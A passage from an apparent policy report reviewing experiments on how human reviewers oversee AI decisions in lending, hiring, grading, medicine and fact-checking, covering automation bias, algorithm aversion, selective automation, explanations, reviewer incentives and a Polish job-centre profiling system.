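Ben Green's case against mandatory oversight depends on the claim that reviewers accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. A bank would struggle to test this on its own loan officers, because it never finds out, for most of the people it refused, whether they would have repaid. Experimenters can plant errors, or at least set how accurate the machine is, and then compare randomly chosen groups of reviewers.

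### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. In the other, they received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

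The researchers trained two kinds of model to predict the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, either alone or with grades from one of the models. In the instructions, the researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned more if their borrowers repaid more, and hiring staff earned more if their recruits did more sums.

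Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory model equally often, but they often went against both. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Bankers with the generic model got back 110 units on average for every 100 they lent, and would have got 120 if they had always taken its advice. Without a model, participants did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, and not automation bias.

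Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Participants working alone favoured women. Those using the fair model showed no such preference, and those using the generic model, which gave men higher grades, were biased against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer account, reports this reversal among the male participants.

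The fair model did not similarly reduce bias by nationality. German participants favoured German applicants, and still did when the model left nationality out. The generic model, which graded Germans above Italians, increased the bias, especially among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when they worked alone. It isn't clear why leaving out gender helped and leaving out nationality did not. But a bank can't assume that removing a characteristic from its software removes it from the decision if the loan officer can still see it.

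The bank could not find this out by asking its staff either. Participants rated the two models as equally fair despite the warning, and how much they said they relied on a model was not significantly related to how often they followed it.

The researchers later interviewed thirteen participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they could judge individual circumstances and "soft" qualities better than a machine, but wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are too few to generalise from. Still, their answers raise a doubt about the "fitting intentions" that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, because a loyal employee may correct discrimination only if the employer wants it corrected.

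The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Its experiment paid participants for good predictions but not for fairness, and the generic model predicted better than the fair one, with an accuracy of 92 per cent against 85 per cent in the banking task. Participants who noticed the discrimination would therefore have lost money by resisting it. The experiment supports the paper's conclusion for reviewers whose only incentive is accuracy, but it did not test what happens when an employer asks for fairness and pays for it.

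### A wrong mark from a colleague or from AI

A wrong mark on a school exercise is much easier to spot than discrimination in a single decision, particularly if the correct answers are already ticked. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed such a mark. Each saw one piece of work in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, and the others saw work with only one, which deserved 2, so the mark was either too harsh or too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI system, and measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

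When teachers were told that a colleague had given the harsh mark, they ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average. When they were told that an AI had given it, they ended up 1.59 points away, a gap about 14 per cent larger. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, which is the paper's main figure.

The label had no clear effect when the mark was lenient. The average gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This estimate alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a test on both groups together found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

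Every mark started three points from the fair one. Teachers closed about half of that distance when the mark was harsh and less than 40 per cent when it was lenient, whoever had supposedly given it. They would have left most of the remaining error uncorrected even if they had thought the mark came from a colleague. Goulas and colleagues observe that teachers anchored on the mark in front of them, meaning that they stayed close to it. A loan officer who sees a refusal before opening the file is in the same position, and a refusal is also the harsh kind of decision for which the AI label made things worse.

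The extra deference to AI was largest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), those who taught humanities (0.53) and those who were confident with technology (0.49). It was close to zero among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The groups' confidence intervals overlap, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But nothing in these results suggests that a school's keenest users of AI will be its best checkers.

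The paper's explanation is that a strict grader looks competent. Its statistical analysis attributes about 73 per cent of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Teachers rated the grader only after marking the work, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. Even when the AI's mark was harsh, they rated it as less able than a colleague, though by a smaller margin. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it able. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

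### A useful signal that doctors discounted

Danish doctors made the opposite mistake in an experiment reported in *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026). The 372 primary care physicians read written cases of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of infection, received a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. For one group the result came from a urine dipstick, a test they use all the time, and for the other it came from a hypothetical AI tool.

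Both methods had the same stated accuracy, with a positive result for 80 per cent of infected patients and a negative result for 60 per cent of uninfected patients. A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (0.8 ÷ 0.4), and a negative result is a third as likely (0.2 ÷ 0.6). By Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by these ratios, a doctor who starts at 50 per cent should move to 67 per cent after a positive result and 25 per cent after a negative one.

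Doctors with the dipstick came close to this, moving their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. Those with the AI tool moved theirs by about 11 points, or 41 per cent less, and discounted negative results most. The paper estimates that a doctor who started at 50 per cent would rise to about 65 per cent after a positive AI result and fall only to 35 per cent after a negative one. As a result, doctors who had intended to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative result if it came from AI.

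About a third of the doctors in the AI group barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7 per cent in the dipstick group. Those in the AI group tended to work in clinics that used e-mail and video consultations less, but they did not differ noticeably in age or prescribing quality. Many wrote that they distrusted the tool or could not see how it worked. None mentioned liability, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without assigning blame to individual doctors. Reviewers who fear discipline for a bad override might reason differently.

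In three further cases, the doctors saw both the AI tool's result and the dipstick result. The researchers told some of them that the tool had already used the dipstick result, so it added nothing new. These doctors changed their estimates just as much as those who believed the two results were independent. In comparable cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick almost doubled prescriptions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two mistakes among professional radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

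Reviewers are at serious risk of counting the same evidence twice. Maria Keller's loan officer sees her score of 540 next to her unpaid phone bill. The bill seems to confirm the score, but it is one of the reasons the score is low. Corroboration under California's SB 947 could have the same problem if the reviewer relies on information the system has already used.

The Greek and Danish results can be reconciled. In both countries, people who were comfortable with technology gave the AI more weight. This did harm in Greece, where every mark was wrong, but would have helped in Denmark, where the signal was informative. The studies also compared AI with different alternatives. Teachers know that colleagues make mistakes, whereas doctors have years of experience with dipsticks, so people could well trust AI more than a colleague but less than a familiar test.

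### Whether the pair beats the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

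A bank deciding whether to employ reviewers needs to know whether they would improve on the software alone. In experiments where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks. People who classified pictures of birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In terms of the break-even rule, the bird group must have had a hit rate of at least 63 per cent to cut the error rate from the AI's 27 per cent to 10 per cent. The hotel group raised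 it to 31 per cent, so they must have spoiled more than 5 per cent of the AI's right answers. A bank therefore can't tell from its software's accuracy alone whether review will help.

Most of these experiments predate generative AI. The follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative systems and uses AI agents to find and code the studies. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The results are much the same. People with AI outperform people alone (*g* = 0.53) but do worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes because few experimenters tested the AI by itself, which is necessary to tell whether the human contributed anything.

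The finding about explanations did change. In 2024, whether the AI explained its answer made no significant difference. In the newer experiments, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that studies with explanations may also differ in other ways.

Medical trials with language models fit the general pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on patient care, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone.

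GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models are far stronger. The 2024 results suggest that the more often a machine outperforms its reviewers, the more often their changes will be for the worse. But that applies when the reviewers and the machine have the same information. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues improved when they received information about the patient that the AI lacked, but not, on average, when they saw the AI's predictions. A better model would still refuse Maria if her record contained somebody else's phone bill, so the case for a reviewer depends on whether that person can find information the software lacks.

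### Why people trust machines too much and too little

In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a reviewer at the bank approves the software's mistaken refusal of Maria's application. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a fraudulent application that the software passed. Disuse, the opposite of automation bias, often develops after a machine has raised too many false alarms.

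Attention accounts for part of the bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced over-reliance to how people allocate limited attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested for data. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. The mandatory report in Sterz and colleagues' example could therefore deter overrides simply because it takes effort.

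More time might not solve the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier research disagrees on whether time pressure increases automation bias. Professional knowledge does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors either. DHInsights reports on experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which doctors were no better at spotting an AI system's classification errors than laypeople had been. In one experiment, the doctors failed to notice that a treatment had no effect, even though they saw that patients recovered at the same rate without it.

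The same person can trust a machine both too much and too little if they cannot tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and such a reviewer overrides 30 of them. On average, the reviewer will overturn 24 correct decisions and 6 wrong ones, and leave 14 wrong ones in place. Researchers would attribute the 14 missed errors to automation bias and the 24 mistaken overrides to algorithm aversion, but both result from the reviewer's low sensitivity. A warning not to trust the machine would not raise that sensitivity, so researchers have also tried changing the procedure, for instance by having people decide before they see the machine's answer.

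In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people were more likely to follow the generic model when its preferences matched their own. Such selective overriding is worse than random overriding in one respect, because the errors fall repeatedly on the same groups of applicants.

### What planted errors cannot show

| Experiment | Decisions per person | Errors in the machine's output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
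| Gaudeul and colleagues | 12 choices between two applicants | Whatever the models got wrong | Depended on one chosen applicant; about €4 to €6 on average |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1 mark | Every mark wrong by three points | €0.50 to charity |
| Huang and colleagues | 9 written cases | Stated error rates, but no true diagnosis | 500 kroner (about $78), whatever the answers |

The Greek experiment measured how well teachers correct errors, but not how often they spoil correct marks, because every AI mark was wrong. A teacher who automatically raised every mark by three points would have looked perfect in the harsh condition. The Danish experiment could show whether doctors responded to the evidence consistently, but not whether a particular prescription was right. Neither experiment gives both of the rates needed for the break-even rule.

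An error is also easier to catch when a mark is three points out and the right answers are listed beside it. Loan officers would see mostly correct refusals, perhaps for months. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make people either rely more on the machine or think more for themselves, and a twenty-minute experiment cannot show which.

The stakes in these experiments were also low. No student failed a course, no patient went without antibiotics, and no participant had to justify an override to a manager. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or might lead them to agree with the machine to protect their careers. Measuring how often people override such systems under those conditions requires records from the agencies that use them.

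The experiments may also underrate reviewers, because participants had to work with what was on the screen. They could not ask an applicant about a gap in employment, request another test or ring the phone company. Getting such information is the most useful thing a reviewer could do about errors like the one in Maria's file.

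## Experiments on how to divide the work between people and machines

If reviewers make a strong system worse on average, a bank might do better with selective automation, but it then needs a rule for which cases to automate and which to send to reviewers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) derive such a rule in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* and test it on fact-checking. They updated the paper in August 2026 to cover a newer model.

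### Which cases the software should decide

Participants judged whether short statements written from Wikipedia pages were true. About 65 per cent of the statements were. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, had already estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, 80 per cent of the statements given a probability of 0.8 were true.

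Software that decides alone calls a statement true if x is above 0.5 and false if it is below. Its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.8 it answers "true" and is right 80 per cent of the time, and at x = 0.1 it answers "false" and is right 90 per cent. V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x and can also look for evidence themselves.

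The software should decide alone wherever V(x), the accuracy of people who see its assessment x, is lower than max(x, 1 − x), its accuracy without them. People could match the software by copying it, and they would do at least as well if they combined its assessment sensibly with their own evidence. Where V(x) is lower, they are overruling the software in the wrong cases, and leaving them out would produce more correct answers.

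In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements. They could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They earned 35 cents per correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20, and saw the right answer after each statement. They did better than GPT-4o when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse when it was outside that range. At x = 0.5, where GPT-4o does no better than chance, they were right 62 per cent of the time.

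The best arrangement therefore automates every case outside that middle range and sends the rest to people, together with the probability x. Because V(x) describes how people respond to a given probability, the researchers could predict the accuracy of arrangements they had not yet tried. They tested these predictions in a second stage with new participants.

| Arrangement | First stage, % correct | Second stage, % correct | Human time per statement |
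|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 73.3 | – | none |
| People decide everything and see x | 73.5 | 72.3 | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough levels of x | 73.2 (predicted) | 72.5 | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without x | 67.3 (predicted) | 68.9 | 48 seconds |
| Selective automation, people see x | 75.1 (predicted) | 74.9 | 20 seconds |
| Selective automation, people do not see x | 74.8 (predicted) | 74.7 | 16 seconds |

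The times are averages from the second stage over all statements, including those the software decided. The predictions were close to the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements on which GPT-4o was confident were also easier for people.

Selective automation did better than the software alone. It also did better than people who saw the software's assessment of every case, and it took less than half as much of people's time. Showing people the software's assessment in the cases they received added only 0.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and software rather than having both work on the same case.

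### Why people overruled the machine

Participants put less effort into statements on which the AI was confident, spending about 40 per cent less time at x = 1 than at x = 0.5. But the main problem was that they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 per cent were true. They remained overconfident even though they saw the right answer after every statement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' neglect of the AI's assessment would raise it by only 0.1.

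The radiologists in the earlier study by Agarwal and Moehring made the opposite mistake. They valued their own information about correctly but gave the AI too little weight. The new paper suggests that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may be more open to advice but overrate themselves. If so, building trust in the software might help radiologists but would do little for these fact-checkers.

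In a small experiment with 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when the two differed. This held after controlling for which answer was right.

### What changes with a better model

The researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, which could search the web. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had in the experiment, and did not run it again. Sol alone classified 86.4 per cent of statements correctly. If people saw its assessment and made every final decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent.

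The best mix of people and Sol would still send people 13.9 per cent of the statements, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o. It would be only 0.4 points more accurate than Sol alone, while the best mix with GPT-4o would be 2.3 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone on the same sample. Most of the statements left for people lie near the edge of the middle range, where people barely outperform the machine.

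Sol may be more accurate than its score. When the researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors, they traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset. If those 20 are typical, Sol's rate of clear errors is closer to 5 per cent than to 14. An organisation that compares people with a very accurate model could end up measuring mistakes in its own labels.

Selective automation also worked in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The study's AI checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of several people. Giving those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

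### How people read a handover

Calculations like these usually assume that people treat a case the software has passed to them as they would any other. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read case descriptions of hospital patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and an AI model gave a separate prediction for each condition.

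Clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time on the diagnoses the model got wrong. Seeing the wrong prediction reduced this to 50 per cent. A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions, and was right 55 per cent of the time. The second group's rate of unnecessary treatment was about the same as without AI, but it failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 per cent for clinicians working alone.

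Everyone in that group had confirmed before starting that a deferral did not mean the patient was healthy. They may still have taken it as a sign of health, or concentrated on the conditions for which the model gave a prediction. A bank should therefore test the wording of its handovers, because a loan officer might take "referred for manual review" as a mild warning about the applicant.

Maria Keller's file would never reach an officer, so no wording would help her. If the software is right in 95 per cent of the cases it decides alone, nobody reviews the 5 per cent it gets wrong. The fact-checkers could also find evidence that GPT-4o had not seen, which a loan officer who reads only the scored file cannot do.

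### When the correct answer is in dispute

The rule needs a correct answer for every case in the trial, first to calibrate x and then to measure V(x). Fact-checking provides one, at least roughly. To learn V(x) for refusals, a bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it normally refuses and wait to see who repays.

For some decisions, no later outcome shows whether they were right. Suppose a benefit office must decide whether a claimant's back pain makes full-time work unreasonable. Experienced officials will disagree, so the office might treat its own past decisions as correct. A model trained on those decisions would look accurate and confident wherever past staff had been consistent, even if they had been consistently too harsh. A reviewer who departed from past practice for good reasons would lower V(x), and the rule would then recommend automating those cases.

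The office could use an outside standard, for instance by asking an appeal tribunal to rule on a sample of cases. It could also count a wrong refusal as worse than a wrong award, because the method can serve aims other than accuracy if the organisation can observe the results. But somebody has to choose the standard, and the choice can influence the reviewers as well as their scores. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explaining the AI's output in terms of a fairness criterion slightly improved decisions. It also suggests that participants may have moved towards the values built into the explanations.

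The finding that people add almost nothing to a strong model therefore holds for questions with a settled answer. If officials and claimants disagree about what counts as unreasonable, a reviewer may help by hearing the argument, but comparing V(x) with max(x, 1 − x) would not measure that benefit.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An organisation that wants people to look at every case can still change how they do it, for example by having them decide before they see the software's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tried this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and rated how likely a defendant was to be guilty. In the last of three cases, a fictitious AI system contradicted the evidence.

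Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's wrong answer, 66.2 per cent got it right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the answer first. The first group then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their verdict, after which only 43.2 per cent were right. In the other group, 34.2 per cent were right at the same step, and the difference between the groups at that step could be due to chance.

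Judging first made people less accurate when the AI was right. In that group, 35.1 per cent judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who saw the AI's answer first. The procedure protects a reviewer's independent opinion only until the AI's answer appears on the screen. An employer could keep the benefit by recording the first judgment and sending any disagreement with the AI to somebody else, though Agudo and colleagues did not test that.

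Deciding first is one of several "cognitive forcing" measures, which interrupt people who might otherwise accept an answer automatically. Others include a compulsory pause or a request to say why the AI might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, reports that such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The measures that work best are often the ones people find frustrating, according to research cited in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A reviewer who has to give a reason for each of 80 decisions may soon start repeating the same one.

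A gentler alternative is to present evidence on the possible answers without recommending one. Benk and Miller compared this "hypothesis-driven" design with ordinary recommendations in an experiment with 290 people. Performance was the same, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence before reaching a judgment and so made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices. An employer that tracked only overall accuracy would miss this change, even though it could affect which applicants are rejected.

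### Explanations shown to reviewers

Most explanations that researchers have tested make people agree with the machine more often, whether or not it is right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on its predictions but hardly changed accuracy. Much of the increase in reliance came when the prediction was wrong.

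In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues had 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople judge whether a tutor had praised a student well, with help from an AI set to be right 80 per cent of the time. Written reasons for the AI's answers led people to follow more of its wrong answers and reject fewer of its right ones, so accuracy did not change significantly. Tutors took about 10 seconds per case with written reasons and 6 seconds with only the AI's answer.

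Explanations can also make people suspicious of the wrong decisions. In a study described in ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*, the University of Texas researcher Maria De-Arteaga and her team had an AI system guess from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words related to gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the job, but the extra overrides were no more accurate. In signal detection terms, the highlighting changed people's threshold for overriding the AI but not their sensitivity to its errors.

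These results need not conflict with the newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people gained more from AI that explained itself. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they become no better at spotting its errors. That kind of gain is not enough for a reviewer whose job is to catch those errors.

Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions that showed people different parts of an AI checker's work on sentences that were difficult for it. When people saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they did best on the sentences it had judged correctly and worst on those it had got wrong. When they saw only its search results and the passages it had selected, they were right 79.3 per cent of the time where the AI was right, compared with 71.3 per cent without help, and did no worse than without help where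 it was wrong. Combining this more limited help with selective automation raised accuracy on the whole set from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent.

Evidence probably works better than argument because a person can check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used mazes in which the explanation could be a line showing the AI's route, so a wrong turn was easy to see. For Maria's loan officer, the equivalent would be the phone bill, showing the name and address. A paragraph on why a score of 540 indicates risk would give the officer nothing to check.

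In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find mistakes in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

### Training, practice and caseload

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers improved most with practice. Between the first and third rounds, people working without help went from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent accuracy. By then the evidence display no longer helped them, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers did not assign practice at random, so some of the rise may be due to which people stayed in the pool. Still, an organisation that tests a display on new staff should test it again a year later.

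Professional training has had less consistent effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Cadets wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public, but they were no more likely to accept correct advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine had used online workers with little reason to try hard.

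A warning takes less effort than any other form of training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* predicts that some providers will treat their duty to enable awareness of automation bias as a duty to notify, and notes that stronger measures could make people discount good advice.

Researchers know little about the effects of lower caseloads. *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the value of extra checking directly, but its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, looking for planted defects in short briefs. The model caught 32 per cent of the defects with one lookup, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. People might use extra time differently, or not use it for checking at all.

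The work would still be dull with fewer files. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed people doing a real oversight task for three months. The problems included repetitiveness and not knowing whether their interventions had made any difference. Telling a loan officer what became of the refusals she reversed would take little effort and might help with the second problem.

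### More reviewers, and rewards for finding errors

A second opinion helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. In the first round at Google DeepMind, individuals were right 75.1 per cent of the time, while majority votes among an average of 5.5 people were right 80.6 per cent.

A bank could ask for a second opinion only when the first reviewer wants to override the software, which would be much cheaper than paying five people to read every file. In the earlier example of 100,000 refusals, a single reviewer corrected 3,000 errors but introduced 3,800 new ones. If a second, equally good reviewer must independently agree before an override takes effect, the pair corrects 1,800 errors and introduces only 152. The second reviewer reads just the 6,800 files that the first wanted to change.

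That calculation assumes the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic when both read the same file. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's conclusion, since the Greek teachers stayed so close to the marks they were shown.

Bonuses for finding errors motivate reviewers less as software improves, because there are fewer errors to find. Suppose a reviewer earns €10 for each error found and finds 60 per cent of them by reading carefully. Careful reading earns an average of 30 cents per file if 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, but only 3 cents if 0.5 per cent are wrong, and skimming becomes the sensible choice. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that adding a small share of cases on which the AI is known to fail, and paying for those too, can keep effort above a minimum. If such cases made up 2 per cent of the files, careful reading would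 earn about another 12 cents per file however good the software became. The added cases have to resemble the system's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that varied with how much a person's judgment was likely to add. These bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they made the work more mentally demanding, and participants completed fewer tasks.

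### A person makes the system more popular and less accurate

Organisations may also add a person to make a system acceptable. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict American pupils' results in a maths test. For each block of five pupils, they could choose estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were equally accurate. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

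Participants who could not adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Being able to adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points. It also made people more confident in their predictions, but the predictions became slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 without adjustments.

People adjusted 64 per cent of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60 per cent of those with the largest errors, which they also changed by less. They had no feedback and no information that the model lacked, so they had little chance of recognising a bad estimate. The loss of accuracy was small, but the findings support part of Ben Green's argument, because human involvement made an algorithm more attractive without making it more accurate. When asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, participants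 answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

### What a large organisation could afford

Selective automation costs less than having people decide everything. The version in which people saw x took about 21 minutes of human time for each additional correct answer compared with software alone. With Sol, it would take roughly 25 minutes, because people would add much less but also see far fewer cases. But these statements took under a minute each. If a loan file took twenty minutes and people added as little as with Sol, each additional correct decision would take nearly twelve hours of human time.

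Requiring a second reviewer for proposed overrides would add about 7 per cent to the number of files read in the example above. Showing the underlying evidence requires some software work but no additional staff. Written explanations are harder to justify, because they lengthened each decision by about 70 per cent in the tutoring experiment without a clear gain. People who judge first must read each file properly, which takes up most of the time that AI assistance was supposed to save. This approach therefore makes more sense for doubtful cases than for all of them.

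None of this catches the mistakes the software makes with high confidence unless someone also checks the cases it rates as clear. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food-benefit payments in the United States. If the AI flagged only 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, checking flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raised that number to 25. The simulation assumes that 80 per cent of flags point to real errors, a far higher share than someone reviewing loan refusals can expect.

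*Counting the Bandages* gives organisations with only a few minutes per file a useful way to work out how much checking is worthwhile. It counts a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes and catch every error, so they save time overall if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contain one. A single lookup catches about a third of errors, so it saves time if the error rate is above 1.6 per cent. If people's checking follows a similar pattern, a bank that can't investigate every refusal could still have someone verify the one entry that lowered the score most, which in Maria's case is the phone bill.

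## Records of systems in use: how often people override, and with what result

Caseworkers at Polish job centres had the final say over software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they seldom overrode it. The labour ministry introduced the software in 2014, and a later government withdrew it in 2019. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* show that caseworkers overrode the result in just under 1 case in 100. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, report fewer than 4 in 100. Rates this low could mean that the software made few mistakes, or that caseworkers were not looking for them.

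### Why Polish caseworkers rarely disagreed

The software used a 24-item questionnaire. It took eight answers from existing records, and a caseworker chose the other sixteen from fixed lists during an interview. The software turned the answers into points, compared the result with fixed limits and recommended one of three profiles. People with profile II could apply for the widest range of training and subsidised work. Those with profile III had no right to any regular programme.

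According to AlgorithmWatch, caseworkers mostly lacked the time to consider each decision in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors. Agreeing with the software was also less work, because they had to justify a decision only if they disagreed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Automation bias is therefore a poor explanation for the low override rate, at least on its own. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on over-reliance has focused on people's cognitive limits and paid too little attention to the policies and organisations they work under.

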